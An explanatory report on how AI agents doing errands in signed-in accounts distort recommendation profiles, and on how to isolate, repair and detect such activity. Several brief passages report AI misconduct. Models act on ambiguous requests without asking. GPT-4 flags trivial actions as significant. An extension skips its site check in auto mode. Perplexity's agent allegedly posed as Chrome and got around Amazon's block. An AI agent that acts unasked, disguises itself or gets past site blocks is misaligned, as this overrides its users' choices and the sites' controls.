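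Builders shouldn't rely on the model alone to decide when to ask. *Task Success Is Not Enough* instructed models to ask if a request was ambiguous, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs. In the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 chose to ask in 15% of the cases that required it and Claude Opus 4.8 in 5%. A much smaller Llama model chose to ask in 88%, although the models ran with different settings. A more capable model therefore won't necessarily ask more often. Training doesn't reliably fix this. None of the models trained for *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) learned to ask when the user's request could refer to more than one contact.

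Models can also be too cautious. In *From Interaction to Impact*, GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's empty history as a significant action. It is safer to write the defaults into the agent's ordinary code, based on the site, the subject and whether the agent is signed in. The model then only has to recognize the subject, for instance that a search is about an illness.

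## Keeping agent activity out of the profile and undoing it

A default such as "search for illnesses logged out" only works if the browser actually separates the agent from the user. The table lists five options, from most to least separation.

| Option | What it protects | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing logged out in a clean browser | The account's history, inferred interests and standing, and the user's own cookies | An anonymous visit in the site's log, with an IP address | Member prices, order history, saved sizes and addresses |
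| A separate account in its own browser profile | The same records, unless the service links the two accounts | A second profile that fills up with errands | Loyalty points, saved preferences, sometimes a second subscription |
| The app's private or paused-history mode | The parts of the profile that the app stops updating | Likes, advertisers' records, account standing | The user's own activity may stop counting too |
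| A programming interface | Browser cookies and history, and contact with trackers on pages | Whatever the service logs under the account | Any function the interface doesn't offer |
| Fewer clicks while signed in | Nothing completely | Every record, with fewer entries | Possibly a less thorough search |

A separate browser profile is not enough if the agent is signed in to the shop as the user, because the shop still logs what the agent does. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends a browser profile with only the accounts the task requires, and gift research might require none. It also warns that an incognito window doesn't isolate an account if the agent's extension and the user's logins still work there.

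The handbook describes another gap, in Claude's Chrome extension. In auto mode, where a classifier can approve the agent's actions, the extension may skip its own check on which sites the agent can use. So someone who wants to keep the agent off a shopping site should both restrict the site in the extension and add a deny rule to Claude Code's permissions.

Some agents avoid these problems by starting logged out. *Mind the Web* (2025), a security study, describes agents that launch a new browser on the user's machine without the cookies or saved passwords from the main one. But sites can still recognize a logged-out browser. When Chouaki and colleagues tested cross-site tracking with logged-out accounts, YouTube stored identifiers in their browsers that it could use to recognize them later. If an agent reuses a logged-out browser, sites could build up a profile from its activity, and earlier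 tasks could affect what it finds later. Deleting the browser profile after each task prevents this.

Reusing a browser is riskier for a company that runs browsers for many customers. tianpan.co's *Browser Agent Session Bleed*, a blog post for engineers, describes a browser that was still signed in as the previous customer when the next customer's task began. Activity from the new task would then go into the previous customer's profile. Clearing cookies may not fix this, because sites also keep login data in other browser storage.

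When a task needs the user's account, the agent can often open fewer product pages by reading the results page first. A list of toys usually shows prices and ratings, so the agent might rule out thirty of the forty without opening them. Under the earlier 2% rule, viewing ten pages instead of forty would give toys 18% of the profile instead of 55%.

### Researching logged out and buying signed in

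Many shopping tasks need the account only at the end. Suppose the agent looking for the nephew's present runs three searches, opens forty toy pages, adds one toy to the cart and orders it. It could stay signed in throughout, or it could do the research in a clean browser, then sign in to the user's account and open the chosen toy through a direct link.

| Events in the account's log | Signed in throughout | Research logged out |
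|---|---|---|
| Searches | 3 | 0 |
| Product pages | 40 | 1 |
| Cart additions | 1 | 1 |
| Orders | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **45** | **3** |
| Toys' share of the profile, 2% rule | 60% | 6% |
| The same, if an order counts as ten clicks | 66% | 22% |

The last row matters because shops may well give more weight to an order than to a page view. Logging out during the research can't hide the order, so the user may also want to exclude it from recommendations afterwards.

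The main drawback is that the agent can't see member prices while signed out. If it signs in to compare the prices of three finalists, the account records two extra page views, for a total of five events, which is a minor addition for keeping a €3 discount. The method doesn't work on sites that show nothing useful before login, and it is unnecessary for tasks like the drug search, which can end without anyone signing in.

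The agent should not sign in from the browser it used for research. Some shops merge a guest's cart with the account at login, and a shop could add the guest's viewing history in the same way. It is better to buy from the user's normal browser, where the account is already in use.

### Private modes and exclusions in three apps

Spotify, YouTube and Amazon let users keep some activity out of their recommendations. These features suit agents because they work without identifying who clicked.

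Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) explains that the company's systems used to treat everything a person streamed as a sign of taste. The engineer who started the project found that sleep music made up more than 30% of his listening and filled his recommendations. Other users had the same problem with children's songs, party music and shared accounts.

Spotify now offers a private session, which has to be started before the activity, and an exclusion, which also works afterwards. According to Spotify's *How to enable private listening*, listening in a private session isn't used for recommendations. The session covers every device on the account, so if an agent plays party music in the kitchen during one, what the user hears on headphones doesn't count either. The session ends after six hours or when the app restarts, so if an agent played rain sounds for eight hours, the last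 two would be added to the profile.

A Spotify user can exclude a playlist or track so that past and future plays of it have less effect on their taste profile. According to Spotify's *Exclude a playlist or track from your taste profile*, this can take up to 48 hours, and longer for some features such as the weekly playlist of new music. If the user excludes a playlist, plays of the same songs from elsewhere still count. An agent preparing a children's party should therefore put the songs in a playlist, ask the user to exclude it, and play them only from there. Hiding or snoozing a song has no effect on the profile.

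When Spotify launched the feature, it kept excluded music in the home screen's shortcuts and the list of recent plays, because these are meant to show what the user played. A tester who checks only those two places could wrongly conclude that the exclusion failed.

On YouTube, the user can turn off watch and search history before the agent starts. YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* suggests this for a school project on a subject that doesn't interest the user. The user has to remember to turn history back on afterward, or YouTube won't learn from their own viewing. Likes can influence recommendations even when history is off, and other activity in the Google account may too. Turning history off and deleting all of it can remove recommendations from the home page.

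The user can also delete videos from the watch history afterwards, but YouTube's help pages describe the effect differently. *View, delete or turn watch history on or off* states that YouTube won't base future recommendations on deleted videos. *Manage your recommendations and search results* says only that removing a video "may reduce the chance" of similar recommendations. Both could be true, since other records might still lead YouTube to recommend videos on the same subject.

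Amazon handles purchases and page views separately. On the *Improve Your Recommendations* page, users can switch off "Use this item for recommendations" for a past purchase, and Amazon gives gifts as an example. For page views, Popular Science recommends removing items from the browsing history, such as Lego sets viewed while shopping for children. Removing forty items one by one is tedious, but users can also clear the whole history with one button.

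Amazon also lets users turn browsing history off, but iDownloadBlog's *How to remove items from your Amazon browsing history* describes this setting as hiding recent history "on this device". It may not cover an agent in a cloud browser, and Amazon may still log the views. A builder should test the setting before relying on it.

### How well the controls remove unwanted recommendations

No published test seems to have used these controls to undo an agent's effects on a profile. The nearest evidence comes from tests with volunteers and scripted accounts, and the results differ widely.

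Spotify reported in 2023 that more than 20 million people had used its exclusion feature and were listening to about 4% more recommended music than before. People who choose such a feature may differ from other users, though an earlier randomized test also found an increase. Neither result measures how much of the excluded music disappeared from the recommendations.

Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) tested YouTube's controls for stopping unwanted recommendations. The study's 22,722 volunteers shared data about their YouTube use and installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each video. Pressing the button triggered one of these controls, which Mozilla had assigned at random. Mozilla concluded that the controls had some influence but most unwanted videos still got through.

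*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports much better results from sock-puppet accounts. In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos on one of four subjects, such as antitheism or the political right, and then applied a single control up to 40 times. The table compares these results with Mozilla's as reported by Engadget.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the subject's share of the home page (Liu and colleagues) |
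|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| Delete from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% or 45%, depending on which videos |

The two columns measure different things, but the gap for "Not interested" is still large enough to matter. Mozilla's volunteers could reject videos on any subject and then go on watching similar ones, while the sock puppets kept rejecting one subject and watched nothing else. A user cleaning up after a gift errand is probably closer to the sock puppets, because the unwanted videos or products share a subject and the user doesn't want to see more of them.

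Deleting watched videos is the closest match to undoing an agent's errand, since the accounts removed roughly everything they had watched. In three of the four topics, the unwanted videos fell to between 0% and 4% of the home page. Antitheist videos fell only from 32% to 24%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Each figure comes from five accounts with ten recommendations per account, so the failure could be due to chance. None of the controls had a significant effect on the suggestions beside a video.

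The "Not interested" button can also overcorrect. Antitheist videos fell from 11% of the home page before the experiment to 2% after the accounts had used the button. Deleting the agent's clicks removes false evidence, but rejecting toys adds new evidence that the user dislikes them. The app could then show too few toys when the user is shopping for the nephew's next birthday.

The newest audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tests what happens when an interest returns on TikTok's mobile app. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 videos and then scrolled through 200 more, watching those on its subject. By then, 38% to 44.5% of the feed was on the subject, compared with 1.5% to 8.5% for accounts that skipped everything.

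The researchers then copied each account by replaying its viewing record to TikTok from new accounts, so that they could test different responses to the next 200 videos from the same starting history. In a first test on cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed if the accounts kept watching them, 16% if they skipped them, and 4.75% if they marked them "Not interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that of an account with no interest in cooking. In 15 further runs, "Not interested" worked significantly better than skipping in ten and about as well in five.

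For the final 200 videos, some accounts started watching the subject again while their copies kept rejecting it. The subject came back in 11 of 15 runs among accounts that had only skipped videos, and in 5 of 15 among those that had used "Not interested". This suggests that a second errand on the same subject could undo the repair. It doesn't show that an unwanted subject returns by itself, because these accounts had resumed watching.

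Kaplan and colleagues warn that real users are less persistent than the accounts in their study. Users may also not find the "Not interested" button, which TikTok puts in the share menu or behind a long press. In Liu and colleagues' YouTube survey, 44% of people didn't know that YouTube had such a button.

The evidence is weaker for ads. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, recruited 201 Facebook users and asked a random half to choose "See less" for ads on parenting or weight control. They found no significant reduction in such ads, but the samples were small, with at most 22 ads per participant, so the study could have missed a real effect. Parenting ads rose by 6.1 percentage points in the group that did nothing and fell by 2.4 points in the group that chose "See less". Weight-control ads rose in both groups, by 13.2 and 7.6 points respectively. Both differences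 favour "See less", but they could be due to chance.

That study's design also resembles an agent errand, because the researchers asked participants who saw no relevant ads to visit advertisers' websites. Some did so after choosing "See less". Facebook's control may stop advertisers from targeting people by a listed interest, but Facebook can also choose an audience based on browsing behaviour. So a user who corrects the listed interest could still see ads because of the pages an agent visited.

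Official audits don't fill the gap. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their recommenders and the largest platforms to undergo independent audits. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, while Meta's auditors checked that users could find and change the option. The paper concludes that such audits overlook how people experience the controls.

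### Why deletion may leave the effect in place

A view of a toy page can affect the log, the profile computed from the log, and the shared model trained on everyone's logs. Deleting the log entry doesn't automatically change the profile or the model. If the shop recomputes profiles on every visit, the toys may disappear from the profile at once. If it recomputes them only when it retrains the model, the toys stay until then.

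In *ERASE*, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) interviewed senior team leaders at European companies whose recommenders serve millions of users. The leaders said that deletions took effect only when their companies retrained the models, weekly or monthly. Someone who deletes the toy views three days after a monthly retraining could therefore wait almost four weeks to see a difference.

Researchers call the attempt to remove data from a trained model without retraining it "machine unlearning". Let D be all the training data, F the part to forget, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set of possible models T:

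P(A(D without F) ∈ T) = P(U(A(D), D without F, F) ∈ T)

The repaired model must be statistically indistinguishable from one that was never trained on the forty toy views. This is hard because, as *Obliviate* (2026) explains, each person's activity becomes entangled with the model's parameters. A toy view slightly changes the parameters for the user, the toy and everything the model connects with them.

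Lubitzsch and colleagues tested seven approximate deletion methods, all faster than retraining, on nine datasets. In one test, they deleted users' data about a sensitive category, such as alcohol for someone with an addiction, and counted how many users still had such a product among their top recommendations. They compared this count with the count from a model retrained without the data, since that model can still recommend a popular product. Some methods matched retraining, but the results varied widely, and general-purpose methods often performed poorly with repeated deletions.

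Partial deletion may also leave similar items in the recommendations. In a case study in *Pre-training for Recommendation Unlearning* (2025), removing one interaction sharply lowered that item's score but barely changed the scores of similar items, which the system could still recommend. Removing many similar interactions might noticeably lower scores across the whole category, but a user who deletes only five of the forty toy views would probably see little change in toy recommendations.

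The delay in updating the user's own profile probably matters more for pollution than traces in the shared model, which are mainly a privacy concern.

### Legal rights to see, correct and delete a profile

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see, correct and delete their personal data, with exceptions. An interest that a shop infers about an identifiable customer is generally personal data, so these rights can cover the inference as well as the log. How they apply to a particular inference is less settled.

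People can ask for meaningful information about how an automated system used their data to reach a result. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right broadly in a case about a credit profile, according to Mondaq. But the right mainly concerns decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it is more useful to someone refused a loan than to someone whose home page shows too many toys. If a company objects that its formula is a trade secret, a regulator or court can examine the material and balance the competing rights, as McCann FitzGerald's *Signposts from Luxembourg* explains.

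Correcting a polluted profile is awkward because the log accurately records that the account opened forty toy pages. The user can challenge the inference that they like toys, but the shop could reply that it recorded a probability, not a fact. The clearest recent ruling on correction, also described by McCann FitzGerald, concerned an authority's incorrect record of a person's gender identity, which is much easier to call inaccurate than a score of 0.7 for toys.

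Deletion and objection are often more practical. The GDPR gives people an unconditional right to object to profiling for direct marketing, without having to prove that the profile is wrong. Whether deletion must also cover trained models is disputed. *Obliviate* treats this as a legal requirement, but the regulation refers to erasing personal data and doesn't mention models.

Companies can refuse excessive requests for access to personal data. In a March 2026 ruling, the EU's Court of Justice described access as a way for people to use their other rights. It also listed factors for deciding whether a request is excessive, including why the person supplied the data and how much time passed before the request. A company might therefore refuse a tester who requests a copy after every errand. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to make refusal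 easier when a company has reasonable grounds to suspect that a request has nothing to do with data protection. It therefore helps to state in the request that the aim is to check and correct the profile.

California's privacy law also treats inferences used to build a profile as personal information, which people can ask to see. Its right to deletion covers information a business collected from the person, so a company might delete the toy views but argue that it can keep the inference.

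### A repair procedure

The procedure below is for errands already recorded in the user's account. The agent can list the entries to delete, but the user should approve the list because deletion is usually permanent.

1. **Save a record of what the agent did.** Keep the agent's log of pages, searches, likes and purchases, with times and the account it used. Save the site's activity page and the current recommendations too, since deletion will destroy part of the evidence. This step fails if the agent kept only a summary, or if its log omits pages that it opened in the background. A formal copy of the account's data can take a month, so it is better not to wait for one.

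2. **Delete the matching history.** Match entries by address and time, and delete them one by one if the user was active during the same period. Bulk deletion is quicker but can remove too much. On YouTube, deleting several videos at once also deletes searches from the selected period. Likes, follows and saved items need separate attention. This step fails if the service only hides the entries, or if the profile doesn't change until the next retraining.

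3. **Correct the listed interests.** Exclude the gift from recommendations, and remove false entries from the service's list of interests or ad topics. Use "Not interested" only if toys keep appearing, because of the risk of overcorrection. This step fails if the service doesn't list the interest that it uses, or if an advertising company has its own copy.

4. **Check again after two weeks.** Compare the same pages with recordings from before the errand, allowing for their normal day-to-day variation. This step fails if nobody saved any recordings before the errand.

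A normal result at two weeks doesn't prove that the deletion worked, since the toys might have faded by then anyway. Checking two or three days after the deletion helps separate its effect from ordinary fading, if the service updates profiles that quickly. If the problem remains at two weeks, the user should check once more after a month, in case the service retrains monthly. If the problem is still there, they can object to the profiling or, if little depends on the old account, open a new one.

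## How platforms can tell agent activity from the user's own

If the shop had kept the agent's forty toy views separate from the user's own clicks, the user would have little to repair. A platform can treat an agent's actions in four ways, and the table shows how each would work for the nephew errand under the earlier 2% rule.

| Treatment of agent actions | What the platform needs to know | Toys' share of the user's profile |
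|---|---|---|
| Count them as the user's | Nothing extra | 55% |
| Discard them | Whether software made each click | 0% |
| Give them a tenth of the usual weight | The same, and how well agents' clicks predict what users want | 8% |
| Keep a second profile for the agent | The same, and whether the user or the agent is asking for the next page | 0% |

Discarding all agent activity also loses useful records, such as the agent's order of the user's usual coffee, while giving it less weight keeps some of that information. A shop could test several weights on past data and choose the one that best predicts what people later click by hand. In this example, a weight of about 0.15 would leave toys at 11%, the same share as if the user had opened six toy pages by hand. No single weight suits every errand, though, because the coffee order should count almost fully and the toy views hardly at all.

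A platform that keeps a second profile for the agent needs rules about what may pass between that profile and the user's. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (Sun, 2026) treats the user and the agent as separate requesters but lets the platform rank items from their joint history. If a shop used the joint history without restrictions, the toys could still appear on the user's home page. The shop would also have to mark which of the agent's actions may influence what the user sees.

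All the treatments except the first depend on knowing whether software made a click. Choosing a weight also requires knowing whose preference the click expresses. A user who looks for the nephew's present by hand makes clicks that don't reflect their own taste, while the agent's coffee order does reflect the user's taste.

### Recognizing the software

Researchers can recognize agents very accurately in experiments. *FP-Agent* describes a test site where seven agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. The researchers trained a classifier to identify each visitor as a human or a specific agent. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed cases, was 0.82 when it used only technical traits of the browser, partly because several agents run in similar browsers and look identical. The score was above 0.999 when it used typing, scrolling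 and mouse movement. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven agents.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents with 30 people and three traditional web crawlers on another test site. The classifier identified every agent and person correctly from behaviour over a full visit. Request timing alone gave 86% accuracy. After only three requests, the combined evidence gave an F1 score of just over 0.6.

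Weak detection early in a visit matters less for profiles than for blocking. A site that wants to block an agent has to identify it within the first few requests, but a shop can wait until the visit ends before deciding whether to add forty toy views to the user's long-term profile.

Both experiments are too small to show how often a busy shop would mistake people for agents. *FP-Agent* tested its classifier on a fifth of the sessions, which would include about 109 human ones. Even if the classifier labelled all of those correctly, its true error rate on human sessions could be up to about 2.7%. On Microsoft Clarity's peak shopping day, there were roughly 1,100 human sessions for every agent session. At that ratio, an error rate of 0.1% would flag more human sessions than there were agent sessions, so a shop that discarded all flagged activity would lose more customer data than agent data.

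Neither study tested a session in which a person and an agent take turns, such as when the user takes over at the payment page. A shop would have to label parts of such a session separately, with less behaviour as evidence in each part. Unlike the researchers, a shop can compare a session with the same customer's earlier ones, but only if it records how all its customers type and move the mouse, including those who never use an agent.

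### Whose preference a click expresses

Even if a platform could recognize every agent action, it would still have to determine which ones the owner directed. *Behind the Prompt* argues that nobody can tell this from a single action. If an agent posts about gardening in a forum at noon, it may have chosen the subject itself, or its owner may have privately told it to write exactly that post at that time. Because private instructions can be as specific as the owner likes, any action fits both explanations. The paper allows for a partial exception when an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could have sent instructions.

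This argument rules out certainty, but one explanation can still be more likely than the other. Suppose users name the product for half of the pages an agent opens, and the agent chooses the product for the rest. If 60% of the named products and 10% of the agent's choices are from brands the user has bought before, then there is an 86% chance that the user asked for a product the agent views from a familiar brand (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1)). A shop could weight the view accordingly, but to learn those percentages it would need a sample of errands for which it can see the user's instructions.

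A shop could learn about an agent's instructions if the agent declared its task. *Behind the Prompt* acknowledges that its argument assumes hidden instructions and that disclosure could partly solve the problem. If the agent declares that it wants a birthday present for a seven-year-old, the shop knows that somebody asked for toys. It still doesn't know why the agent chose a wooden train over a plastic one. The user may have asked for wood, or the agent may have chosen the train because of its position on the page, a bias that agents showed in the ACES mock shop. The declaration could also be false. A private instruction can produce any declaration, just as it can produce any click, so the paper's argument still applies.

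For the user's profile, however, whom the errand is for often matters more than who directed each click. Although the user told the agent to look for toys, the toy views are weak evidence of the user's own taste. A short declaration that the purchase is a gift and that the interest ends on the nephew's birthday would be enough to keep the views out of the lasting profile, and it would reveal less than the full prompt.

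The type of task is another clue. Abdollahpouri and colleagues rate reordering the usual printer paper as fully suitable for an agent because the user can state the preference in advance and the agent can check the result. They rate finding a gift for a sister as poorly suited because people often work out what they want while looking. For the same reason, a platform could give a reorder more weight than a gift search, although the paper doesn't propose this.

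### Damage to shared models

Platforms also have their own reason to separate agents' clicks from users', because they train shared models on everyone's activity. *Behind the Prompt* tests this with data from Moltbook, a Reddit-like network where every account belongs to an AI agent. The data cover 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents in the 12 days after the site launched in January 2026.

The researchers ranked the agents by five signals, including a verified email address, a confirmed owner and a reputation score. They then trained a click model on the agents' upvotes. Click models of this type estimate the chance of a click by multiplying the chance that a user looks at a position by the chance that the item there appeals to them. The researchers measured the model's accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one.

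When agents from the bottom 40% of the ranking supplied half of the training data in place of agents from the top 40%, AUC fell from 0.640 to 0.586. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the model lost nearly two-fifths of its advantage over guessing. The 8.5% fall mentioned earlier understates this loss. AUC began to fall as soon as the less validated agents entered the data.

*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* tested whether a recommender can learn an agent's tastes at all, using a longer record of Moltbook. The researchers trained nine methods on nine weeks of activity and had them predict which new forums each agent would join in the tenth. Methods based on which forums tend to share members did best. One standard method that learns a profile for each user did worse than recommending the most popular forums. Adding the agents' written persona descriptions didn't help.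 Predictions for agents also didn't get worse as the gap between training and test data grew, whereas predictions for people usually do because their interests change.

Too little data could explain part of this. Even after the researchers removed the least active agents, the rest had used an average of only 2.2 forums each, which is little to build a personal profile from. But if agents generally lack lasting tastes, a second profile in a shop would be useful mainly for keeping the agent's clicks separate from the user's, and the shop would serve the agent better by using the agent's stated goal.

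Neither study offers much evidence about accounts that a person and an agent share. Moltbook has no human clicks, and its agents aren't shopping for anyone. *Behind the Prompt* compares more validated agents with less validated ones, not agents with people. An agent in a personal account works for somebody with real preferences, so its clicks may well carry more information than a Moltbook upvote.

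### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity shows that a large retailer objects to agents that don't identify themselves. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a customer's signed-in Amazon account. According to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent*, Amazon first asked Perplexity in November 2024 to stop using such agents. Amazon blocked a new version in August 2025 and alleges that Perplexity then got around the block.

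In a letter to Perplexity on 31 October, Amazon (2025) said its store helps customers find products based partly on "each customer's own browsing and shopping history". Amazon sued in November. In the complaint, quoted in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, it accuses Perplexity of making Comet's agent look like a person using Google Chrome, and claims the agent interfered with the "individualized shopping experience" Amazon had spent decades building.

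These statements suggest how pollution could occur at Amazon. If the store uses browsing history and can't tell the agent from a person, it can't easily exclude the pages the agent viewed. But in these passages Amazon objects that customers who use the agent miss the benefits of personalization, not that the agent's clicks make personalization worse. Educated Guesswork replies that these customers chose Comet because they wanted a different experience, and that Amazon's own ranking includes products that sellers pay to promote. Perplexity likewise argued that Amazon was worried about shoppers seeing fewer ads, which Amazon disputed, according to FindLaw.

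Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop Comet from shopping on Amazon while the case continued. The judge reasoned that Perplexity had permission from users, but not from Amazon, to enter the users' accounts. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused the order within about a week and threw it out on 4 August.

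The main issue in the appeal was who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) summarizes the court's account of how Comet works. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. On the record before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and that the assistant is a tool, not a person who could break the law. The claim under California's equivalent law failed for the same reason.

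The ruling may not protect agents that work from a cloud browser, because the company's own machines then contact the shop. WSGR Data Advisor advises developers to avoid such direct connections. The court also left open claims under other laws and noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users.

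On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected a further request from Amazon and left the court's August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon had amended its complaint to allege that Perplexity told the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. If that statement concerns how Comet connects to Amazon, the allegation could weaken the factual basis of the ruling. Amazon has also blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

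The ruling does not settle what Amazon may or must do with the user's profile. The court decided who accesses the store when an agent visits, but it did not decide whose preferences the agent's clicks reflect. Amazon could accept that the user made the visit and still give those clicks less weight, or it could count them in full. The ruling does not give users a right to have an agent's activity kept separate, or require Perplexity to label that activity so that Amazon could separate it.

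### Signed identification and its price

Platforms could recognise agents much more easily if the agents identified themselves. *FP-Agent* describes Web Bot Auth, an emerging system in which an agent cryptographically signs part of each request. The site then checks the signature against the public key of the agent's operator. A signature is much harder to forge than a browser name, which any software can copy. Checking signatures also avoids the false alarms of behavioural detection, because a person's ordinary browser would not send one.

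A signature shows which operator sent the request, but not what the task is for or whose taste a click reflects. A shop would still need a declaration of the task, and the signature wouldn't prove that the declaration was true.

The bigger obstacle is that signing is voluntary and can put an agent at a disadvantage, because a site can block a declared agent as soon as it arrives. According to The Decoder, Amazon holds that outside AI services must operate openly and respect a service's decision not to take part. An agent's maker that follows this rule could lose access to the largest shops. The 151 apps that refused the Doubao phone's assistant show how common refusals can be.

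Sites could also charge AI bots for access, as Cloudflare's pay per crawl system lets publishers do. *FP-Agent* points out that such billing depends on recognizing the bots, so an agent that doesn't identify itself may avoid the fee.

Long before AI agents, new browsers imitated established ones because, as Educated Guesswork explains, sites often disable features for browsers they don't recognize. Even Chrome's identification text includes the names of its rivals' software. This makes Comet's use of Chrome's name less unusual, but using that name also hides whether a person or the assistant is acting.

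The benefits to the user may not outweigh these risks. Suppose an errand is worth €2 and one shop in four blocks declared agents. Declaring the agent then costs the user €0.50 on average, before any fee, while the expected harm from toy recommendations in the earlier example was €0.25. A shop could change that calculation by promising to admit declared agents and keep their clicks out of the user's profile, and it would get cleaner data in return.

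### Letting the user hold the profile

Some researchers propose moving the main profile from the platform to the user or the agent. Each shop sees only part of a person's activity, but an agent working across several shops can combine the parts. In Sun's model, the agent sends each platform an explicit goal, such as a laptop with long battery life for under $1,000. It then collects the platforms' results and ranks them itself, using a history kept on the user's side, so the shops have less need to guess the user's tastes from clicks.

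Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* that even a readable profile is too fixed, because people want different things at different times. They propose a "user-controlled intent layer" that also holds temporary goals, exclusions and limits on what the agent may do. For the nephew errand, the layer could contain an entry for toys that expires on his birthday. The user could read and change the entry, which isn't possible with the long list of numbers in a typical recommender.

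*AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026), a working prototype, shows that software on the user's side can improve on a platform's recommendations without the platform's cooperation. It starts from the list of related items on a product page. A language model picks a promising item, opens its page in the background and adds the recommendations there to a pool. After up to eight such steps, the model chooses ten items that meet the user's stated wishes.

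Sato tested the method on existing datasets with a simulated shop, using 100 users from each. In one test, the user wanted five products below $19.99 and five at or above that price. The shop's own list met this condition 16% of the time, and AgentRecommender's list met it 64% of the time. For films, the user wanted equal numbers from before 1990 and from 1990 onward. The platform's own list never met this condition, while AgentRecommender's list met it in 68% of cases.

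On a real shopping site, however, the method could cause the problem it is supposed to help with. Looking at ten products could generate up to 80 extra page views, and if the software was signed in, the shop might log them all as the user's interests. Reusing recommendations saved during ordinary browsing, which Sato suggests to save time and reduce the load on the site's servers, would also reduce this pollution.

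Platforms would still have their own profiles of users even if users held profiles themselves. Liu and colleagues expect user-held profiles to form a layer above the platforms' profiles, so a shop could still log what the agent opens. Platforms may also refuse to provide the connections that such agents need. Sun, like Abdollahpouri and colleagues, expects people to keep handling entertainment themselves, so video and music services' records of what people play would stay important.

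An agent's profile of the user can be wrong too. A mistake such as the supposed holiday in Portugal could affect every shop and travel site the agent visits, whereas a polluted shop profile mostly affects one shop. The user could at least correct the agent's mistake in one place. The agent would also have to choose between the user's conflicting wishes, such as a request for healthier food and a habit of ordering pizza. If the agent's maker earns commission, it might resolve such conflicts in a seller's favour.

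Privacy is probably the most serious objection. A profile that covers shopping, travel and health reveals more than any one platform's record, and an agent could infer things from the combination that the user never told anyone. Keeping the profile on the user's side helps only in part. Sun expects platforms to try to reconstruct it from the goals the agent sends. Liu and colleagues also warn that being able to move a profile between services is of little use unless the user can also withdraw it. Once a shop has copied the profile, the user may have no more control over that copy than over the profile the shop built from clicks.
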